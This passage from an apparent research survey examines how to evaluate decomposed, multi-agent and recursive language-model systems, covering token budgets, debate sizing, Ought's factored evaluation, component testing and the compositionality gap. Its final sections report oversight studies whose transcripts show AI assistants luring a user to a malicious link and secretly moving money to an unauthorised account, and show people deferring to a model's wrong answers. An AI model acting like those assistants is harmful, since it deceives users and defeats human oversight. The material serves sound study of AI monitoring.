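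The count could also be right, because the visible text may be only a summary of the reasoning, and a summary would level off no matter how long the model thought. But the mismatch reverses at a cap of 100, where the counter reported 84 tokens for the sequence and the visible text came to about 670. Neither number reliably measures how much the model reasoned.

Tran and Kiela therefore compare systems by requested budget, the only quantity they could control. This makes the experiment repeatable but doesn't make the systems' actual budgets equal. Open models are better for the main curve because researchers can enforce the cap and count the tokens themselves.

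The wording of the prompt can also change the baseline's accuracy across budgets. When Tran and Kiela asked the single model to consider several interpretations before answering, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on MuSiQue at every cap, with accuracy rising from 26.3% to 35.2% at 100 tokens. The same prompt usually lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy, so experimenters should tune the baseline's prompt separately for each model.

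### Why one reader should win, and when it might not

Tran and Kiela explain the single model's advantage with the data processing inequality, which implies that an ideal reader of the full context C does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages workers write about it. They prove this by noting that anyone who has C could write the same messages and then answer from them by the same rule.

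This proof assumes a reader who makes perfect use of everything in C, which real models don't do. For example, the product of two large primes already determines both primes, so a message that names them adds no information in the mathematical sense, but it still helps a reader who couldn't have factored the product in time. The inequality also has no term for the token budget, so it can't predict where two budget curves will cross.

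To allow for imperfect readers, Tran and Kiela replace C with a degraded version, C̃. More degradation can't improve the accuracy of an ideal reader of C̃. But the workers' messages still come from C, so they may carry more information about the answer than C̃ does, in which case a divided system can be more accurate than a single reader of C̃.

In a test on MuSiQue with Qwen3-30B, a cap of 1,000 tokens and no damage, the single model's accuracy was 26.0% and the sequence's was 22.9%.

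| Damage to the text | 30% of it | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 24.5% / 22.1% | 21.6% / 21.9% | 22.9% / 21.5% |
| Replaced with a mask symbol | 23.4% / 22.1% | 22.3% / 22.3% | 22.0% / 23.1% |
| Replaced with random tokens | 24.3% / 21.7% | 23.1% / 22.3% | 20.0% / 22.5% |

The sequence clearly outperformed the single model only when random tokens replaced 70% of the text, and then by just 2.5 points, or about 29 questions. In a fourth test, which added up to 30 irrelevant sentences, the single model did better throughout.

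The software damaged the model's own reasoning after the model had finished thinking and before it wrote its answer. With 70% of its reasoning replaced, the single model scored 20.0%, the same as with a cap of 100 tokens, so the damage probably erased most of the benefit of thinking. The sequence may have lost less because its workers also pass on written results, which the software did not damage. Because the question stayed intact, the experiment provides little evidence about long or confusing documents. To test whether a tree copes better with those, an experimenter has to lengthen or corrupt the source text.

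### Reading and thinking from the same budget

Nguyen and colleagues use the competition between reading and thinking to predict the best number of debaters. For n debaters, the room left for each one to think is

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

where W is the size of the window, q the length of the question, m the length of a message and c the fixed instructions. The theory connects this room to accuracy in three steps.

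1. The chance that one debater is right depends on g. It is close to zero when there isn't enough room for a solution, rises steeply, and levels off at a ceiling p:

   β = p × g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

Here g₀ is the room at which a debater reaches half the ceiling, and κ sets how steep the rise is. A vote succeeds if the right answer is more popular than the most popular wrong one. If a share w of wrong answers agree on the same mistake, the right answer's lead is δ = β − w(1 − β). Debaters tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have correlation ρ, n debaters are equivalent to only n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent ones.

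The best group size is the n that maximises

S(n) = δ(n) × √(n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)))

Nguyen and colleagues estimated p = 87.4%, g₀ = 256 tokens and κ = 6.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on grade-school maths problems. The correlation was about 0.35, and roughly 40% of wrong answers agreed. With their typical lengths of 128 tokens for a question, 320 for a message and 64 for instructions, a window of 2,000 tokens gives the following results.

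| Debaters | Room to think | Chance that one is right | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 87.4% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,488 | 87.4% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1,168 | 87.4% | 1.09 |
| 4 | 848 | 87.4% | 1.15 |
| 5 | 528 | 86.8% | 1.18 |
| 6 | 208 | 16.8% | −0.24 |

Five debaters is the best group size, and adding a sixth makes performance collapse. The experimenter can predict the best size without running a debate, by testing one model at several budget caps and collecting a few independent answers to each question. With the budget for this preparation held equal, the predicted sizes scored on average 1.4 points below the best size for each setting, while always using the largest group scored 26.8 points below.

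Debate can beat a vote among the same number of independent models only if reading other answers raises the ceiling p enough to make up for the room those answers take up. In a direct test with two models and two benchmarks, reading one other answer helped one model and hurt the other on both benchmarks, with changes in accuracy ranging from −3.8 to +4.1 points. With Qwen2.5-7B on the maths problems, voting and debate both levelled off at about 94% in windows of 6,000 to 32,000 tokens.

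Nguyen and colleagues disagree with Tran and Kiela about the value of one long chain of reasoning. On the same maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B working alone with a limit of 8,192 tokens wrote only about 275 and scored 88.9%, while debate scored 93.7%. Self-consistency produced the same gain without any exchange of messages, so the gain came from repeated attempts. Tran and Kiela's questions depend more on recalled facts, and repeated attempts help less when a model has never learned the fact it needs.

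The formula applies only when reading and thinking share a window. If reading took no room away from thinking, m would be zero and the largest group would always be best. In a tree, the limit falls on the worker who combines replies. With the lengths above, four replies would leave 528 tokens for thinking and five would leave 208. A tree with more subquestions would need an extra layer to combine them. (The five models in these tests had at most 12 billion parameters, and their solutions were short. Models that reason for thousands of tokens would run out of room in much larger windows.)

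### Tasks that reward more workers

The shape of the curve also depends on the task and the model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system in 260 configurations with matched compute. On financial analysis, which splits into separate parts, a system with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than the single agent in relative terms. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every multi-agent system did 39% to 70% worse.

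Once a single agent got more than about 45% of a task right, adding agents tended to reduce performance, though the statistical model behind this finding explains only about 37% of the variation in results. The finding still suggests that a curve drawn for one model may not hold for its successor. Tran and Kiela found little difference between arrangements when they removed the cap and tried newer Gemini models on MuSiQue. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a sequence, both about nine points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

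### Longer texts and deeper recursion

Decomposition can help more when the work grows faster than the text. *Recursive Language Models* tests this with tasks whose work grows at different rates. Finding one phrase takes about the same amount of reasoning however long the text is. OOLONG requires classifying nearly every entry, so the work doubles when the text does. In a harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, the answer depends on nearly all pairs of entries, so doubling the text quadruples the work. As the texts grew from about 8,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5 reading them directly did well at finding the phrase, worse on OOLONG and worst on OOLONG-Pairs.

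They also varied how deeply calls could nest. At depth 0, GPT-5 could search the text with code but not call a helper. At depth 1 it could call GPT-5-mini, and at greater depths the helpers could call further helpers.

| Task | GPT-5 reading directly | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code base | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions across 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
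| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

On OOLONG-Pairs, the score rose with every added layer of helpers. Higher spending doesn't explain the rise, because a query cost $0.69 at depth 0 and $0.33 to $0.39 at depths 1 to 3. This is the closest result to the curve that supporters of decomposition hope for, but OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 queries, and the depth setting allows nesting up to a limit without requiring any. On the other tasks, adding layers after the first hardly changed the score. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, adding one layer raised the OOLONG score from 43.5 to 48.0 but lowered the score on the code questions from 66.0 to 56.0.

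*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* gives a theoretical reason to let recursion depth grow with the problem. If the depth is fixed, recursive calls can solve only problems that a single model could also solve by summarising its notes and clearing its context. If the depth can grow, they can solve a much larger class of problems with the same context per call. The theorems show what error-free workers could solve, so they don't predict a tree's accuracy.

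### The depth-5 tree that Ought never tested

In 2020, Ought wrote that it wanted to show accuracy improving with depth, and that a depth-5 tree should reliably settle more claims than a depth-2 tree. It never tested trees deeper than depth 2, and its data couldn't distinguish accuracy at depth 2 from accuracy at depth 1.

Film reviews were too short for the experiment Ought had in mind. Its depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average, or about 3.2 subclaims per root claim. A depth-5 tree that branched at the same rate would have about 152 steps, 105 of them at the bottom. With 200 characters of quotes per step, judges could see 21,000 characters across the bottom steps, four times the length of the longest reviews, so the text has to grow along with the tree. An experimenter could keep each judge's limit fixed and test claims about texts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 characters at several depths.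 If decomposition works as Ought hoped, shallow trees should become less accurate as the texts get longer, and deep trees should lose less accuracy.

The growing number of steps in deeper trees is a second obstacle. Under Ought's rule that every step must pass, judges who accept 99% of valid steps would accept 96% of true claims at depth 2 but only 22% at depth 5. At four ratings per step, one depth-5 tree would also need about 600 ratings, compared with the 1,552 that Ought collected for all its depth-2 trees.

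Ought's long-term aim was for judges to spot-check complex arguments, which would avoid most of this. If the second expert picked the weakest subclaim at each layer and judges rated only that path, they would rate five steps in a depth-5 tree, and the same judges would accept 95% of true claims. This depends on the second expert finding the faulty branch, so the experiment would also have to measure how often that happens.

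## Testing single components or the whole tree

An end-to-end test runs the whole tree on the root question, so it gives no result until the tree finishes, and some trees never finish. One tree with 42 subquestions in Ought's 2019 game still had no answer at the root after more than two months.

Every question in that game needs an answer from each of the two experts and a choice by a judge. The root and its 42 subquestions therefore take at least 129 assignments, and more whenever a judge asks something and returns after the replies. If one person on a branch stops working, every judge above that branch has to wait.

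Scoring only the finished trees would make the method look more accurate than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 trees finish and 50 of those are right, an accuracy of 83%. If the other 40 stalled because their questions were hard, and only half would have come out right, the accuracy over all 100 is 70%. Experimenters should set a deadline beforehand and have the judge at the root give a best guess for any tree that is unfinished by then.

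### Making trees small enough to finish

Ought tried three ways of shrinking the work, and each of them leaves something untested.

Oracles, participants who are fully informed, came first. Ought added them to Mosaic in 2018 to answer the subquestions that would provide the least evidence about whether decomposition works. A tree where the root has four subquestions and each of those has four more contains 21 workspaces. If an oracle answers three of the root's four subquestions, ordinary workers have to fill only six of them.

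An experiment that uses oracles doesn't test whether bounded workers could have answered the subquestions that looked easy. If the three subtrees that oracles replace would each have been right 90% of the time, independently, all three would have been right only 73% of the time, whereas the oracle is nearly always right. An oracle who knows the whole text may also slip a useful detail into a reply. Experimenters can hold oracles to the same character limit as ordinary workers, and can also give a random tenth of the oracles' subquestions to ordinary workers to measure how much worse the workers do.

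Working with oracles also led Ought towards factored evaluation. Someone has to decide which subtrees to expand, and one demanding option is to leave the choice to an adversary who wins by finding a case where decomposition fails. An experiment with oracles and such an adversary is close to a game in which a malicious expert tries to mislead a judge.

But evaluation trees also grew too large, so Ought introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The honest and the malicious expert agree on one path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. If every judge asked six questions, the three layers below the root would need 258 judges, whereas a single path through them would need three.

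This rule excludes the judges' mistakes on all the other branches from the result and makes the result depend on how well the experts choose the path. If a malicious expert lies on two branches, only one of the lies can be exposed, although that may be enough for the judge. The flaw may also be in the step from the subclaims to the conclusion. In the argument about the film that China had banned, the four subclaims could all be true and the conclusion would still not follow from them. Experts who followed one of the subclaims would get a correct verdict on it and leave the mistake at the top unexamined. To estimate how much the rule leaves out, an experimenter could have judges play a random sample of the abandoned branches afterwards.

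Ought later planned to test strategies on single-layer trees and add layers once those worked. Such trees finish quickly, and their failures are easy to trace. But they can't show how a judge handles replies from other fallible judges.

### Finding the part that fails

A component test examines one kind of node alone, which uses fewer resources and makes it clearer what to fix. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding agents, points out that one end-to-end run can take hours and yields very little information. A low score shows that something failed, but not whether the cause was the context, the tools, the checker or the way the task was split.

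In 2023 a group at Ought described a method for finding the fault. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, worked on programs that call a language model to answer questions about research papers, for use in Elicit. One of the questions was which placebo, if any, a clinical trial had used. The method has five steps:

1. The developer writes a simple program. For the placebo question, one step finds the most relevant paragraph and another writes an answer from it.
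2. The developer runs the program on papers for which people have already written correct answers.
3. Someone, or a language model, scores the program's answers against the correct ones.
4. The developer reads the traces, which record the input and output of every call, to see where a wrong answer came from. The program may have found the wrong paragraph, or found the right one and misread it.
5. The developer improves the failing step, for example by splitting it further or rewriting its prompt, and returns to step 2.

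A final test on held-out papers measures the gain. On the placebo question, the program had wrongly concluded that 14 of 48 trials had no placebo, and in all 14 it had missed the paragraph that most clearly mentioned one. The researchers therefore had the model check every paragraph and combine the results. They also added a branch that examined each patient group, but the traces showed that it contributed almost nothing.

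| Task | Size of the test | Baseline | Refined program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo | 20 trials | 25% | 65% |
| Describe how well patients kept to the treatment | 135 patient groups | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 questions | 38% | 69% |

The baseline in all three rows was the program Elicit used at the time, which ranked the paragraphs with a small model and passed the best one to a GPT-3 model. This was already a two-step decomposition, and it cost much less than its replacements, which ran the larger model on every paragraph. For the placebo task, Reppert and colleagues also tried putting the paper straight into the prompt, which got 30% of the descriptions right. The 40-point gain on that task was eight trials out of 20.

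The papers gave any information about adherence for only 56 of the 135 patient groups, so a program that always replied "not mentioned" would have been right 59% of the time. That makes 59% a better baseline than 53% for judging the 70% result.

That 70% may also be slightly high, because it is the best score among six refined versions that the researchers ran on the test set. They also seem to have decided what to fix partly by looking at the test papers. They report that 51 false "not mentioned" answers made up 80% of the errors, which implies about 64 errors in total, and 53% accuracy on the 135 test answers would leave about 63. The result on language-processing papers is more convincing in this respect, because there the researchers mostly reused what they had developed on clinical trials, and the same version scored highest.

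In the paper's most useful experiment for anyone testing a tree, Reppert and colleagues replaced the step that selects paragraphs for the adherence question with an oracle and left the writing step unchanged. Accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, so bad selection accounted for about 24 points of the shortfall. The other 23 remained even when the model had the right paragraphs. Without the oracle, better selection alone raised accuracy to 61%, and adding worked examples to the writing step raised it to 70%.

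Later researchers have used the same method on longer chains of steps. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that build data pipelines, scores them in three ways. The component score is calculated with perfect inputs to each step. The cascading score uses the inputs the agent produced, so a failure carries forward. The success rate counts only pipelines in which everything is right. In a chain of four equally weighted tables where the agent makes a mistake only in the second, the component score is 75%, the cascading score 25% and the success rate zero.

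In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 solved the final statistical comparison when they received it as a separate task, but no agent passed it at the end of a full run, when it depended on the output of every earlier stage. The experimenters inserted correct inputs at two points in the pipeline to locate the failures. Every agent failed one early stage, body tracking, even when it was tested alone, so a test of that component would have been enough to predict trouble in the full run.

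### Predicting the whole from its parts

Component accuracies also give a prediction for the whole tree, which an end-to-end test can then confirm or contradict. If a tree needs ten steps, each is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole tree is right

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of the time. A measured accuracy well above or below 60% means that one of the assumptions is wrong.

The whole tree will be more accurate than component tests predict if workers repair each other's mistakes, for instance when an aggregator ignores a reply that makes no sense. It will be less accurate if steps that work separately fail in combination, perhaps because two workers use the same word in different senses, or if the component tests used cleaner inputs than the tree supplies. Small drops in accuracy at each step can compound. If each step is right 92% of the time on the inputs it actually receives,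 ten steps are all right 43% of the time.

Even without any of this, dependence between errors can change the figure a lot. If each of the ten steps fails on 5% of questions, the tree's accuracy can range from 95%, when all the steps fail on the same questions, to 50%, when no two steps fail on the same question and their error rates add up.

| Measured accuracy of the tree | Possible explanation |
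|---|---|
| Above 95% | Workers repair mistakes, or wrong steps sometimes lead to the right answer by luck |
| 50% to 95% | The pattern of errors could explain it without anything else |
| Below 50% | Steps do worse in the tree than in their tests, or the tree lacks a step it needs |

So the total alone often can't answer the question, and experimenters need a record of which steps went wrong in which trees. Trees with a wrong step and a right root are evidence of repair. To test whether the inputs are responsible, experimenters can save each node's inputs from the full run and repeat the component test on them.

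The prediction also has a wide margin of error. With 95 right answers in 100 component trials, the Wilson interval for a step's accuracy runs from 89% to 98%, so the predicted accuracy over ten steps runs from 31% to 80%. About 1,000 trials would narrow that range to roughly nine points either side of the prediction.

True-or-false questions need an adjustment, because a tree with a faulty step can still be right by chance. If the 40% of trees with a faulty step are right half the time, the expected accuracy is 80%. Under Ought's rule that every step has to pass, the product predicts only the share of true claims that judges accept. Judges reject a false claim if they reject any one step, so accuracy on false claims depends mostly on how often they catch the faulty step.

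*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies a similar multiplication to the evaluation of AI agents. If an evaluation loses 30% of the valid signal in task generation, 20% in simulation and 25% in judging by a model, about 42% is left. The paper describes this as optimistic when the models at all stages come from one provider, because they may share biases that the estimate for each stage misses. A tree has the same problem if copies of one model both act as workers and grade the component tests. The component scores will be too high, and the whole tree will perform worse than predicted for no visible reason.

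### The compositionality gap

A model can answer every subquestion correctly and still fail to combine the answers. In 2022 Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap. They measured it as the share of full questions a model got wrong, among those for which it answered all the subquestions correctly. According to Reppert and colleagues, Press's team found a gap of around 40%, which narrowed when models reasoned step by step and narrowed further when they asked and answered follow-up questions.

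Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured newer models. One of their tasks gives a book's title and asks for its author's birth year. They checked separately whether the model could name the author from the title and give the birth year from the author. The gaps below cover four tasks with 100 examples each.

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
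| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% down to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% down to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first | 41%, 31% |
| GPT-4o, then o4-mini, which reasons first | 49%, 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, with no improvement between the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning before the answer helped more, most of all for o4-mini. These numbers and the 40% from 2022 can't be read as a trend, because Press and colleagues asked questions in ordinary sentences, while Khandelwal and Pavlick gave pairs of inputs and outputs. Their models are from 2024 and 2025, and the reasoning models of late 2026 may well have a smaller gap.

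Some of the gap may come from unreliable recall rather than a failure to combine facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) argues that a model can answer a subquestion correctly once without reliably knowing the answer. If it independently recalls each of two facts 80% of the time, it will recall both in only 64% of attempts, so the measured gap would be 36% even if it always combined them perfectly. The paper requires consistent answers to several wordings of each subquestion before counting the model as knowing the answer, so that the remaining gap reflects a real failure to combine facts.

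Even with this filter, some failures remained. Training a model on chains of one length removed most of these failures at that length but helped only weakly with slightly longer or shorter chains. This is a reason for caution about Ought's plan to start with single-layer trees, although a model that learns to chain facts is rather different from a group of judges.

The gap also exists across languages. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models answered both subquestions correctly and still got the two-step question wrong in up to 18% of cases. They also sometimes got the two-step question right without answering the subquestions correctly, so failing a component test doesn't always mean failing the whole task. A finding by Khandelwal and Pavlick may explain such cases. When a model had to give the birth year of a film's director, they could find no trace of the director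 inside the model, which seemed to go directly from the film to the year.

The compositionality gap is easier to measure with isolated workers than in a single model, because the worker who combines the replies receives them as text. An experimenter can give that worker only correct replies and count the wrong answers at the root. That count is the tree's compositionality gap, and recall errors by workers lower in the tree can't inflate it.

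### When no subtask asks the question

These checks all score existing steps, so they miss any step the planner forgot. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem in their 2026 study of people and AI working together.

In subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini splits a question into subtasks, answers each one and states its confidence. People recruited online then answer the subtasks on which its confidence is below 0.8, and GPT-5-mini combines the answers into a final one. The average question had about nine subtasks, two of which went to people. The researchers tested this on the 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had been least confident, so the results don't describe ordinary questions. The table gives the number of correct final answers when people's answers to each subtask are combined by majority vote.

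| Dataset | Questions | People alone | Subtask delegation | GPT-5-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY (long texts) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Three deception datasets | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
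| Total | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Xu and colleagues report the first three rows as gains of 10, 25 and 18 points over people alone, which amount to two, four and two questions. On QuALITY, delegation only matched GPT-5-mini, and people received 0.5% of the subtasks, so most of that gain probably came from the model's own reading. Over all 122 questions, delegation did worse than either people or the model alone.

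In the deception detection task, participants had to say whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The paper's introduction reports no change in accuracy on this task, but its detailed results show that accuracy fell to zero. The three datasets contributed seven, six and four transcripts, and with delegation all 17 answers were wrong.

In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten subtasks about gardening, including weed removal and keeping cats away. In another, an agent was secretly moving money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks covered topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment verification. GPT-5-mini answered all 14 with high confidence, so no person saw any of them. Neither set of subtasks included checking whether the assistant was misbehaving.

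Random guessing would score zero out of 17 only about once in 130,000 tries. Always answering "not suspicious" should also have done better, since about a third of the transcripts in the full datasets were honest. Either the least confident cases were nearly all deceptive, or many of the final answers didn't address the question.

A component test would have found little wrong here. The gardening answers may all have been correct, and multiplying the scores of ten nearly perfect steps gives nearly 100%. Similarly, on the BIG-Bench logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini translated each person's statement into formal logic but included no subtask for solving the puzzle. On some GPQA questions, it was at least 90% confident in every subtask, but its final answer was wrong.

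Testing the planner directly would catch these failures. The experimenter takes the list of subtasks, supplies a correct answer to each, and asks someone who has seen nothing else to answer the root question. Nobody could tell from ten correct pieces of gardening advice that the tutor was dishonest. The test takes little effort because it needs no workers below the root, and it would have been worth running before recruiting any.

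*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a follow-up study, tried to prevent the problem. The model first writes out the overall objective and why each subtask matters to it. It can split unresolved subtasks again, and the person reviews the final answer. Three people judged each of 3,957 questions, most of them about safety. Their majority vote was correct 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with the new form of delegation.

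That gain of two points conceals a large loss. On questions that Gemini, the model giving the assistance, got wrong when it worked alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions it got right, their accuracy rose by 11.5 points. People had mostly become better at agreeing with the model. On one dataset, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtask answers, so there was little left for them to do except review its work. (The researchers did not randomise people between the conditions, so some of the difference may come from who took part.)

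The questions that the model gets wrong matter most for oversight, and reporting only the accuracy at the root would have hidden the change. Reporting accuracy separately by whether the expert or model is right requires no additional data. In the follow-up study, some questions asked people to judge an AI agent's plan. With delegation, the share of detailed unsafe plans that they judged correctly fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.
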